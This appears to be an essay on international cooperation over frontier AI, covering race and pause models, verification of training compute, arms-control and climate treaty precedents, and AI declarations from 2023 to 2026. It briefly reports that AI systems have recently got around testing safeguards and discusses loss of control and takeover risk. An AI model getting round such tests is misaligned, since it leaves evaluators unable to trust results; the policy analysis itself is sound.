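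Roussel and colleagues argue in a preprint that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and commissioned some of this polling. The polls show that a pause could be popular, but they are weak evidence of how leaders in Washington and Beijing see the danger. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

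How much states fear losing a race also affects whether they keep an agreement and how carefully they race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which being overpowered by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, though it acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Accounting for that preference could make breaking an agreement more tempting, especially when catastrophe is unlikely, because a state would have less to fear from losing the race that follows. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less fear of losing always makes the race safer, but the teams are already racing and decide only how carefully to do it.

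*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the causes of excessive speed into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Making developers pay for the damage they cause abroad would reduce the second cause, but it would not stop a state from wanting to arrive first.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

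In the models, states know how the risk depends on their choices, but nobody actually knows at what point an AI system would become too capable to control. Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this kind of uncertainty can destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014. In groups of ten, each person could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Members could announce their plans but did not have to follow them.

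Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only a range around that number. Reaching 150 required expensive chips. The middle column below shows what one more chip was worth to its buyer if the group's total was within the range. With a range of 20, for example, an extra chip reduced the chance of losing €15 by 5 percentage points, which was worth €0.75, and also paid the buyer €0.05.

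| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | €15.05 if it tips the balance | 80% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 40% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 0% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 0% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where an expensive chip stopped being worth its €1 price to the buyer. A sharp threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem because every contribution could be decisive, but blurring the threshold brings the dilemma back.

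Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game could help a group avoid a collective loss. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

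The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent with a known threshold and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. The vague warning left it at 38 per cent. The precise warning raised it to 61 per cent, but with ten groups in each condition this increase was not statistically significant. The precise warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups paid the $132 needed for complete safety, although this was just $2 per person more than an equal share of $120.

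These results are discouraging for agreements that depend on a danger line for AI. Experts disagree about whether such a line exists, and no test can place it within 10 per cent. The experiments may also overstate the chances of cooperation, because a player who held back money gained no power over the others. However, governments have ways to punish those who contribute too little, which the players lacked. An agreement could also use an artificial line that everyone knows, such as a limit on computation, but states would then need a reason to respect it other than fear of what lies just beyond it.

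In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, states pause in a wider range of cases when there is moderate doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, because a state is more willing to wait if it isn't sure there is anything to win.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Competition has already weakened one company's promise to pause development. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, used to say it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way, becoming more careful only as its lead grows. Anthropic's new promise is more believable but less useful, because extra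 caution would matter most in a close race.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower progress in capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

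Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the tools needed for a controlled slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. This worry is reasonable because a limit on new training lets those companies keep their existing models and makes it harder for others to catch up.

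A matching promise can help because each company knows that the other will accept the same burden. But this promise covers access for evaluators and doesn't oblige either company to slow down. An evaluator inside OpenAI can tell Anthropic whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace only if the companies have set one and the evaluator is allowed to report on it. Companies that coordinate their pace may also break competition law unless a government permits the coordination.

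The US government has shown no wish to slow its own AI development. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A few days earlier, he had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the agreement commits neither side to slow down. His administration may think disaster unlikely or the potential gains very large. It could also be refusing as a bargaining move, to leave the burden of slowing down to others.

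Many Americans who oppose a pause give China as the reason. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as arguing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but it works against a mutual one only if China would cheat and the United States wouldn't find out in time.

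### What inspectors would have to see

Detection can deter a state from racing even when both states are tempted to. In the game with D = 10, a state scores 6 by going fast while its rival is careful, compared with 5 if both are careful. If the rival notices early enough to go fast as well, the cheating state scores only 0.5. Cheating therefore lowers a state's expected score when the chance of such early detection is above about 18 per cent. Inspectors need no power to punish, because the rival's response is the punishment, but they have to detect the cheating before the lead is decisive.

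Chips are the easiest thing to check. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 8,000 years on one chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but is busy only 40 per cent of the time. With 30,000 such chips, it would take a little over three months. That many chips draw tens of megawatts and need a large building with heavy cooling. Satellites can spot such sites, and inspectors can compare the number of chips inside with sales records.

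Neither method shows what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and banning customer use would be far more expensive than limiting training. Inspectors would also have to check that a developer hadn't split one large run among several sites. Some dangerous improvements come after the main training run, when developers teach a model to use tools or let it practise tasks.

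A developer could prove what it had trained by keeping a log of the training run, with copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training and check that they got the same results. Researchers have mainly tested such methods on models far smaller than those at the frontier. The log could reveal trade secrets, so a Chinese company would be unlikely to give it to American inspectors, or an American company to Chinese inspectors. With hardware-enabled guarantees, the chips would perform some of the checks and report only whether their owner had followed the rules. Both states would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips or hidden a back door in them.

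Older chips without these features would remain in use for years. The limit would also need regular revision. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. As this cost falls, the projects inspectors need to find become smaller and easier to hide.

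For now, inspectors could probably find a very large undeclared data centre, and could count the chips in a declared one if the host let them in, but they could not reliably confirm that a rival had stopped training dangerous models. Ho and colleagues thought in 2023 that adequate monitoring between rival great powers would be "highly difficult", and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for new tools, which suggests that the existing ones are inadequate. An agreement that limits only the largest training runs is much closer to being verifiable than a promise to develop AI carefully.

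### Two precedents from arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can join a ban and secretly violate it when there is no verification. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, though Emery-Xu and colleagues put the toll at over 100. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

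States negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. An AI agreement would face the same objections.

Yet states have rarely used biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that this may be because the weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. That situation resembles the game with D = 40. If so, states have held back more from fear of the weapons than because of the convention. That fear did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them, perhaps because its leaders expected to keep a laboratory under control. AI developers may be just as confident about their own laboratories.

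Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and check states' declarations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, states get access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a model to show that a similar bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. The lagging state gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. For AI, the difficulty is finding discoveries that are valuable to the lagging state but don't help it build the technology it gave up.

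The inspectors have missed important programmes. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared ones. Detection has not always stopped a country from building a bomb. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The agency has no power to impose sanctions, so it reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

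South Africa refused to open all its reactors to the IAEA, and the United States cut off exports of nuclear fuel, but South Africa had still assembled six nuclear weapons by 1990. It then dismantled them for its own reasons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let IAEA inspectors verify the dismantling. Neither the agency nor the US embargo had prevented South Africa from building the weapons.

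The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to begin with the United States and China, because the frontier companies are based there. It could report a violation by either country to the Security Council, but the accused state would have a veto.

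## Agreements that must hold without an enforcer

The United States and China both hold a veto in the UN Security Council, so an agreement between them to restrain their AI developers would last only as long as both wanted to keep it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating, given how the others would respond.

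In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains that no state has to sign or ratify a treaty, and that often nobody can make a state that ratifies one meet its legal duty to comply. A treaty can therefore fail because too few states participate or because the participants break its terms.

### Joining a treaty and keeping its terms

Compliance looks like the smaller problem, because states keep most of the treaties they join. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were optimistic about this record. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording or a lack of means, and thought that helping a state comply usually worked better than punishing it.

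In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that governments may mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no punishments because no state gains much by breaking it.

For example, suppose a country already planned to test every frontier model for four weeks before release. It would comply fully with a treaty that requires three weeks, without changing its plans. If the treaty instead requires twelve weeks and the country manages only nine, it breaches the treaty but still tests each model for five weeks longer than it had planned.

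Barrett thinks that both sides neglect participation. A state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, and it can usually leave after giving notice. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members can credibly punish that, they can deter smaller breaches with smaller punishments, which do less harm to the members imposing them. A treaty that can keep its members therefore needs little more to make them comply. But it is hard to find a punishment that the other members would carry out, since it usually hurts them too.

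This argument depends on the other members noticing a breach. The Soviet Union cheated while remaining a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, since everyone would have seen it leave. A government with a secret AI project would have the same reason to remain a party, so compliance needs separate attention wherever inspectors can see little.

### Ten countries and one treaty

A made-up example shows how many countries a self-enforcing treaty can keep as members. Ten identical countries each choose whether to act, for instance by adopting a strict safety standard. Acting costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 1.5, so without a treaty none acts. If all ten act, each nets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

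Now suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to act. If three sign and act, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them leaves, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by continuing to act, so they stop. The country that left then gets 0 instead of 0.5, so all three stay.

With four signatories, each gets 1.5. But if one leaves, the other three still gain by acting, so they carry on and the leaver gets 3 without acting. The treaty shrinks back to three members. Economists call a group internally stable if no member wants to leave and externally stable if no outsider wants to join, and only a group of three is both in this example.

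If acting costs more, the stable group is larger:

| Cost of acting | Stable number of signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5** | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| **5.5** | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| **8.5** | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The treaty with the most members in the table achieves the least. With a cost of 8.5, nine of the ten countries join, because the treaty collapses if any of them leaves. Each country would gain only 1.5 even if all ten acted, so there is little to win, though diplomats could present the high membership as a triumph. With a cost of 2.5, there is far more to win, but the treaty misses out on 52.5 of the possible 75.

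In every row, outsiders do better than signatories, so each country would like others to form the group. The theory predicts how many countries will join, but not which ones.

A model of vaccination also produced a stable coalition of three countries. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models 15 identical countries whose travellers carry an infection across borders. Coalition members choose a vaccination rate together, and the rate rises as more countries join. This rewards a country for joining and punishes it for leaving, but the punishment is mild, and outsiders also benefit because they import fewer infections.

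Real countries differ from one another, especially in frontier AI, where most have no developer to restrain. The examples are therefore more useful as a warning about how to interpret a long list of signatories than as a forecast of how many countries will sign.

### Why repeated play is not enough

The ten countries decide only once, but real governments deal with each other for decades. Suppose they all act every year and agree that if one of them stops, everyone else will stop for good. With a cost of 2.5, a country that cheats gets 9 instead of 7.5 in the first year and 0 every year after, so cheating leaves it worse off unless it cares very little about the future. The folk theorems of game theory show that sufficiently patient players can use threats like this to sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation.

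Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. Once a country has cheated, each of the other nine gets 6.5 a year if they keep the agreement going without it and 0 if they carry out their threat, so they will probably keep it going. The cheat can foresee this and expects to get 9 a year indefinitely.

A gentler punishment can work between two countries. If acting costs 1.5, each country gets 0.5 when both act. A country that cheats must then act alone for a year. The other country gets 1 that year instead of 0.5, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. But if one of the ten countries in the first example has to act alone, the other nine get 1 each instead of 7.5, so they would rather forgive it at once. Barrett concludes that with three or more countries, full cooperation may be impossible to sustain, and that it is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains.

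This is more encouraging for AI than for climate policy, because few states host leading developers. If the United States resumed dangerous training, it could not rely on many other countries to keep holding back, and China would have strong reason to respond. But reciprocity depends on the threat of later retaliation, which would come too late if one year of cheating could give a state a permanent lead.

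### Matching another country's effort

Countries can also make their promises depend on one another from the start. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, model two countries that first announce matching factors and then decide how much to cut their emissions. Country 1's total cut is

A₁ = a₁ + m₁a₂

where a₁ is the cut it makes unconditionally, a₂ is the other country's unconditional cut, and m₁ is the rate at which country 1 has promised to match it. Country 2 has the same formula with the numbers swapped. Each country picks its matching factor and its unconditional cut purely in its own interest. Even so, both end up with lower emissions and higher payoffs than they would have had without an agreement.

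Countries D and E from the earlier example on crowding out show why. D's promise to match E was enough to bring both to the optimum of 6 units each, because every unit E supplied then added two to the total. If both promise to match one for one, each also ends up contributing 6, for example 3 unconditionally and 3 as a match.

The scheme's weakness is that it depends on both countries keeping their promises. If E has contributed its 6 and D then withholds its match, D contributes only 3 and scores 81 instead of 72, while E's score falls to 54. Molina and colleagues assume that countries can commit to their matching factors. They also found errors in an earlier proof that the scheme works for any number of countries, so whether it works for more than two is still an open question.

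For frontier AI, two countries may be enough to start. The United States could offer an extra month of testing before release for every month that China adds. But each government would have to be able to check how long the other had tested, and a month of lax testing is worth much less than a serious one. Matching is easier for things outsiders can measure, such as spending on safety research or the size of the largest training run.

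### Kyoto kept its rules and lost its members

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries, which together were to emit about 5 per cent less in 2008–12 than in 1990. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. In his 1999 article, Barrett complained that the negotiators had worked hard on the targets but given little thought to who would participate and how to enforce them. He warned that the protocol might never enter into force, or might not last if it did.

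The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, which had agreed to a 7 per cent cut but never ratified the treaty. Canada ratified a 6 per cent cut and then let its emissions rise. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent of that shortfall. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and withdrew a year later, before any penalty could apply. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused targets for the second period, so a penalty added to a future target would not have affected them either.

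Yet all 36 countries that took part in the whole first period met their targets, although nine needed to buy credits from elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from former communist countries, where heavy industry had collapsed in the early 1990s. Meanwhile, global emissions rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010. The case clearly illustrates the argument by Downs and his co-authors that high compliance can reflect targets that demand little.

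Researchers disagree about how much the protocol reduced emissions. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it had cut domestic emissions in countries with targets by about 7 per cent. But emissions from what those countries consumed did not fall, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared major emitters with combinations of similar countries without targets and found very little evidence of a reduction.

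### Paris kept its members and let them choose

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every state promised to help keep warming well below 2 °C and to aim for 1.5 °C. Governments write their own pledges and update them every five years. They are legally required to submit these pledges but not to fulfil them, so they have little reason to refuse to join.

Barrett offers a respectable argument for this design. A broad but shallow treaty can beat a narrow but deep one when wide participation lowers the total cost of the effort. Under the cost formula g²/2 used earlier, ten countries supplying one unit each would incur a total cost of 5, while two countries supplying five units each would incur 25. However, even when every country joins, each still free-rides by doing too little.

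In 2020, Molina and colleagues cited an estimate that the world would warm by 3.2 °C by 2100 even if countries met their pledges. By November 2025, the UN Environment Programme was estimating 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries met their pledges and 2.8 °C under the policies then in place. The pledges would cut global emissions in 2035 to about 15 per cent below their 2019 level, but keeping warming to 2 °C requires a cut of 35 per cent, and 1.5 °C requires 55 per cent.

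The pledges have improved but are still far too weak. The agreement explains only part of the improvement, since solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same years and the forecasters changed their methods. Many countries also missed the deadline for new pledges, which was in February 2025. By the end of September, only 60 countries, with 63 per cent of global emissions, had announced targets for 2035. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026.

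### The AI declarations so far

Since 2023, governments and the leading companies have signed several non-binding texts on frontier AI. No treaty that includes both the United States and China yet sets binding limits on it.

| Text | Who joined | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study the risks together |
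| **Seoul company commitments**, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish safety frameworks and stop if a risk would be intolerable |
| **Paris summit statement**, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the United States or Britain | Six broad priorities for AI |
| **Carolina Principles**, September 2026 | All G20 members | Avoid new AI regulators and consider the cost of delay |
| **Call for Control**, September 2026 | 22 leaders, without the United States, China, Britain or France | Mandatory testing and a possible UN institution |
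| **Paris call**, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four other organisations | Outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and shared results |

The Bletchley Declaration included the governments that an agreement on frontier AI would need, and they accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But they made no definite commitments, so no government could later violate the declaration.

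The Seoul commitments went much further. The 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a level defined in advance. But each company sets its own level and can rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its own pledge to pause.

Safety was less prominent at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The final text, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions safety in one of its six priorities, together with openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics. The statement required little of its signatories, but Britain still did not sign. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that Britain cited its "national interest".

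The United States proposed the Carolina Principles at a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina. According to Business Standard, they call for governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new bodies to govern it and work closely with companies when vetting new technology. Every G20 member backed them, including China and Russia, and the organisers planned to ask G20 leaders to formally adopt them at their December summit in Florida. The principles were easy to support because a government can follow them without doing anything new.

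Later that month, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a very different text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It warns of serious risks to safety and security and notes that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards. It demands "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Governments would also coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Twenty-two leaders back the call, including those of Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission (Hindustan Times, 2026).

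Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye thus supported both texts within a month, although one opposed new bodies to govern AI and the other favoured exploring a new international one. By November, Australia had also announced a new domestic AI safety regulator, despite its support for the Carolina Principles.

The Paris call followed on 9 November, after President Macron brought together about 50 participants. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) gives the list of signatories released by the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and BetaKit notes that Google and Meta are not among them. Global News names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting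 and stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister and the US Treasury secretary also took part, but neither country is on the list.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. Evaluations will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the results will go into a public repository unless they are sensitive. The signatories will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Governments promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

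Much of this adds little to the largest signatories' existing obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers testing, outside evaluators and incident reports, and California already requires its large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The promises of a public repository and work on cross-border liability go further. If a victim in Australia could sue an American developer, the developer would have to take into account some of the harm that it can now ignore.

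The more demanding these texts are, the fewer governments have signed them. Most governments that signed the demanding ones give up little by doing so. Finland and Norway host no leading frontier developer, so mandatory testing would slow down companies in other countries. Canada and France give up more, because they host Cohere and Mistral. The United States and China could do the most, but the only texts both have backed are the Bletchley Declaration and the Carolina Principles, which require almost nothing of them.

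### Does soft agreement lead to law?

Declarations have sometimes led to binding rules. States signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 that required no specific cuts, and agreed on cuts in Montreal two years later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not a treaty, but governments turned most of it into two binding covenants in 1966. A government may agree to a strong statement more readily if it can still back out. By the time binding rules are negotiated, it has officials who know the subject and voters who remember the statement.

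Something similar has happened with AI. The companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and California made publication compulsory for large developers the following year. Most of them had already written such documents by then, so complying took less work than it would have in 2023. These successes were picked with hindsight, though, and nobody keeps a list of the declarations that led nowhere.

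Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content of the Paris call. But he told Global News that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." He worries that a government can sign a declaration instead of passing a law. Canada's government has reasons to prefer a declaration. It signed the Paris call alongside Cohere, a company in which it had just announced a $1.6 billion investment.

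A soft agreement helps to build whatever norm it contains, including a norm against regulation, so the Carolina Principles are a harder case for optimists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the meeting that companies rather than public officials should be responsible for making their products safe. A government that wants to block an AI law can now tell its parliament that the whole G20 advised against new regulators.

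Agreements without an enforcer seem to depend on governments having to report back. The climate and ozone conventions set up regular meetings at which governments had to explain what they had done, and those meetings produced the later treaties. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris call gives no timetable or sanctions. The signatories could agree on a timetable without agreeing on sanctions, for instance by setting a date to publish their first evaluation results. Britain, which plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, could also ask members what they have done since North Carolina.

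### The proposed UN institution

In the Call for Control, the leaders ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes a defined capability level. UN secretary-general António Guterres supports the idea and told reporters that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable.

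Such an institution could be useful without the power to punish, because in the race game described earlier, even a modest chance of early detection could make cheating a losing strategy. The United States and China may also find it easier to admit inspectors from an international body than from each other.

The power to convene could also help with uncertainty about the danger line, which undermined cooperation in the climate experiments. Governments could agree in advance to meet when a model reaches a particular score on a particular test, and they would then have to explain themselves at a time they had not chosen.

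As Hindustan Times points out, the leaders have not created an agency or named any thresholds, and governments would still have to negotiate both. A developer could cross a threshold with an unreleased model, and nobody outside would know unless inspectors had access to the laboratory. Some campaigners do not want to wait. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded to the leaders with a statement titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build more capable AI.

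The United States is the main obstacle to an international enforcer. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). An international institution cannot inspect a laboratory in California if the US government objects, and China is unlikely to accept inspections that the United States refuses.

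The countries behind the Call for Control could still begin without the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in the Paris call to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and a small international team could ask to be among them. The team would gain experience and tested methods, which would save time if the two governments later decided to join. Until then, it would see only what the companies chose to show it, and Google, Meta and most Chinese developers have not promised any access.

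## Developers that can relocate and markets whose rules reach abroad

A government that cannot get an international agreement can still regulate on its own. Developers may respond by moving the restricted work to places with laxer rules, which economists call leakage. This makes the rules less effective at improving safety worldwide. Developers may instead apply the strict country's standard everywhere, because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. Other countries are then protected without having to regulate.

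### What a developer can move

Some parts of a frontier developer's business are much easier to move than others.

| | How quickly it can move | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres and power** | Usually over a year for a large new site | Permits, construction and grid connections |
| **Chips** | Weeks | Export controls and the need for a site with power |
| **A training run** | Days, if the developer has capacity elsewhere | Spare chips at the other site |
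| **Staff** | Months | Visas, families and rival employers nearby |
| **Incorporation** | Months | Taxes, shareholders and courts |
| **Release** | Immediately | Lost sales in the market it avoids |
| **Customers** | Hardly at all | Their homes and businesses |

A developer can shift a training run without moving a data centre, because engineers in San Francisco can start the run wherever their company has enough chips. American developers already use sites in other states, and OpenAI is a partner in a large project in Abu Dhabi. Cheap power, land and willing investors explain these choices better than safety rules do, but the same sites would be available if California limited training within the state.

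How much leakage to expect therefore depends on what a law applies to. California's SB 53 applies to the developer, and the EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a company can't escape either by moving its computers. A rule about what data centres may train would be much easier to avoid that way.

### Threats to leave and actual departures

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, concludes that factories have not moved in large numbers to "pollution havens" to escape strict environmental laws, though she notes that some examples remain. Governments have long feared such moves. A common explanation for why more factories have not moved is that pollution control is a small part of most companies' costs, compared with wages or transport.

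Leakage can occur even if no factory moves. After the Kyoto Protocol, countries with emission targets imported more carbon-intensive goods. Similarly, a country with strict AI rules might keep all its existing developers while founders start new companies elsewhere.

For frontier developers, tests and paperwork are cheap compared with chips. Waiting is a greater burden, because a developer can lose its lead in a few months. The record on pollution is therefore reassuring about requirements to test and report, but less so about rules that make developers wait.

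So far, AI companies have threatened to leave more readily than they have left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and in 2025 it signed the Code of Practice. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is unknown whether they would have left.

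In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but he cited a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. Moving to Texas would not exempt an AI developer from California's SB 53.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or a training run to escape a safety rule. But today's rules burden developers so little that we can infer almost nothing from this about how they would respond to a cap on training.

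### How one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the opposite effect its name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Her later article sets out five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market.
2. Its regulators have the capacity to enforce their rules.
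3. It is willing to adopt strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital.
5. Companies find it difficult or expensive to maintain different standards for different markets.

If these conditions hold, companies may apply the EU standard everywhere, which is a "de facto" Brussels effect. A "de jure" effect occurs when other governments copy the law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already meets the strict standard has a reason to want its domestic competitors to meet it too. Bradford thinks companies often change their behaviour without any other government changing its law.

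Data protection is the closest precedent. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a study in which 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users the rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company first decides whether Europe is worth staying in, and then whether to sell the European version of its product elsewhere. A hypothetical developer that makes $400 million a year in Europe before spending $60 million to meet EU rules would stay, because it would still profit there. It would then compare what it would lose by selling the compliant version outside Europe with the cost of maintaining a second version.

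| EU requirement | Loss abroad with one version | Cost of a second version | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer training at a small loss of quality** | $30m | $200m | One version worldwide |
| **A filter that some customers dislike** | $30m | $5m | Filter in Europe only |
| **Safer training at a large loss of quality** | $300m | $200m | Two separate models |

Even in the last row, the developer makes $140 million in Europe. It would leave only if the loss abroad and the cost of a second version each exceeded $340 million. The two kinds of safer training would protect people equally well, but only the cheaper one spreads beyond Europe. A market can therefore export modest safety measures more easily than ones that make products much less attractive.

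### The five conditions and frontier models

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when the draft AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models. They expected the effect to depend partly on whether the final law covered the models, which it did, and on whether compliance required "early forking", a fundamental change early in development.

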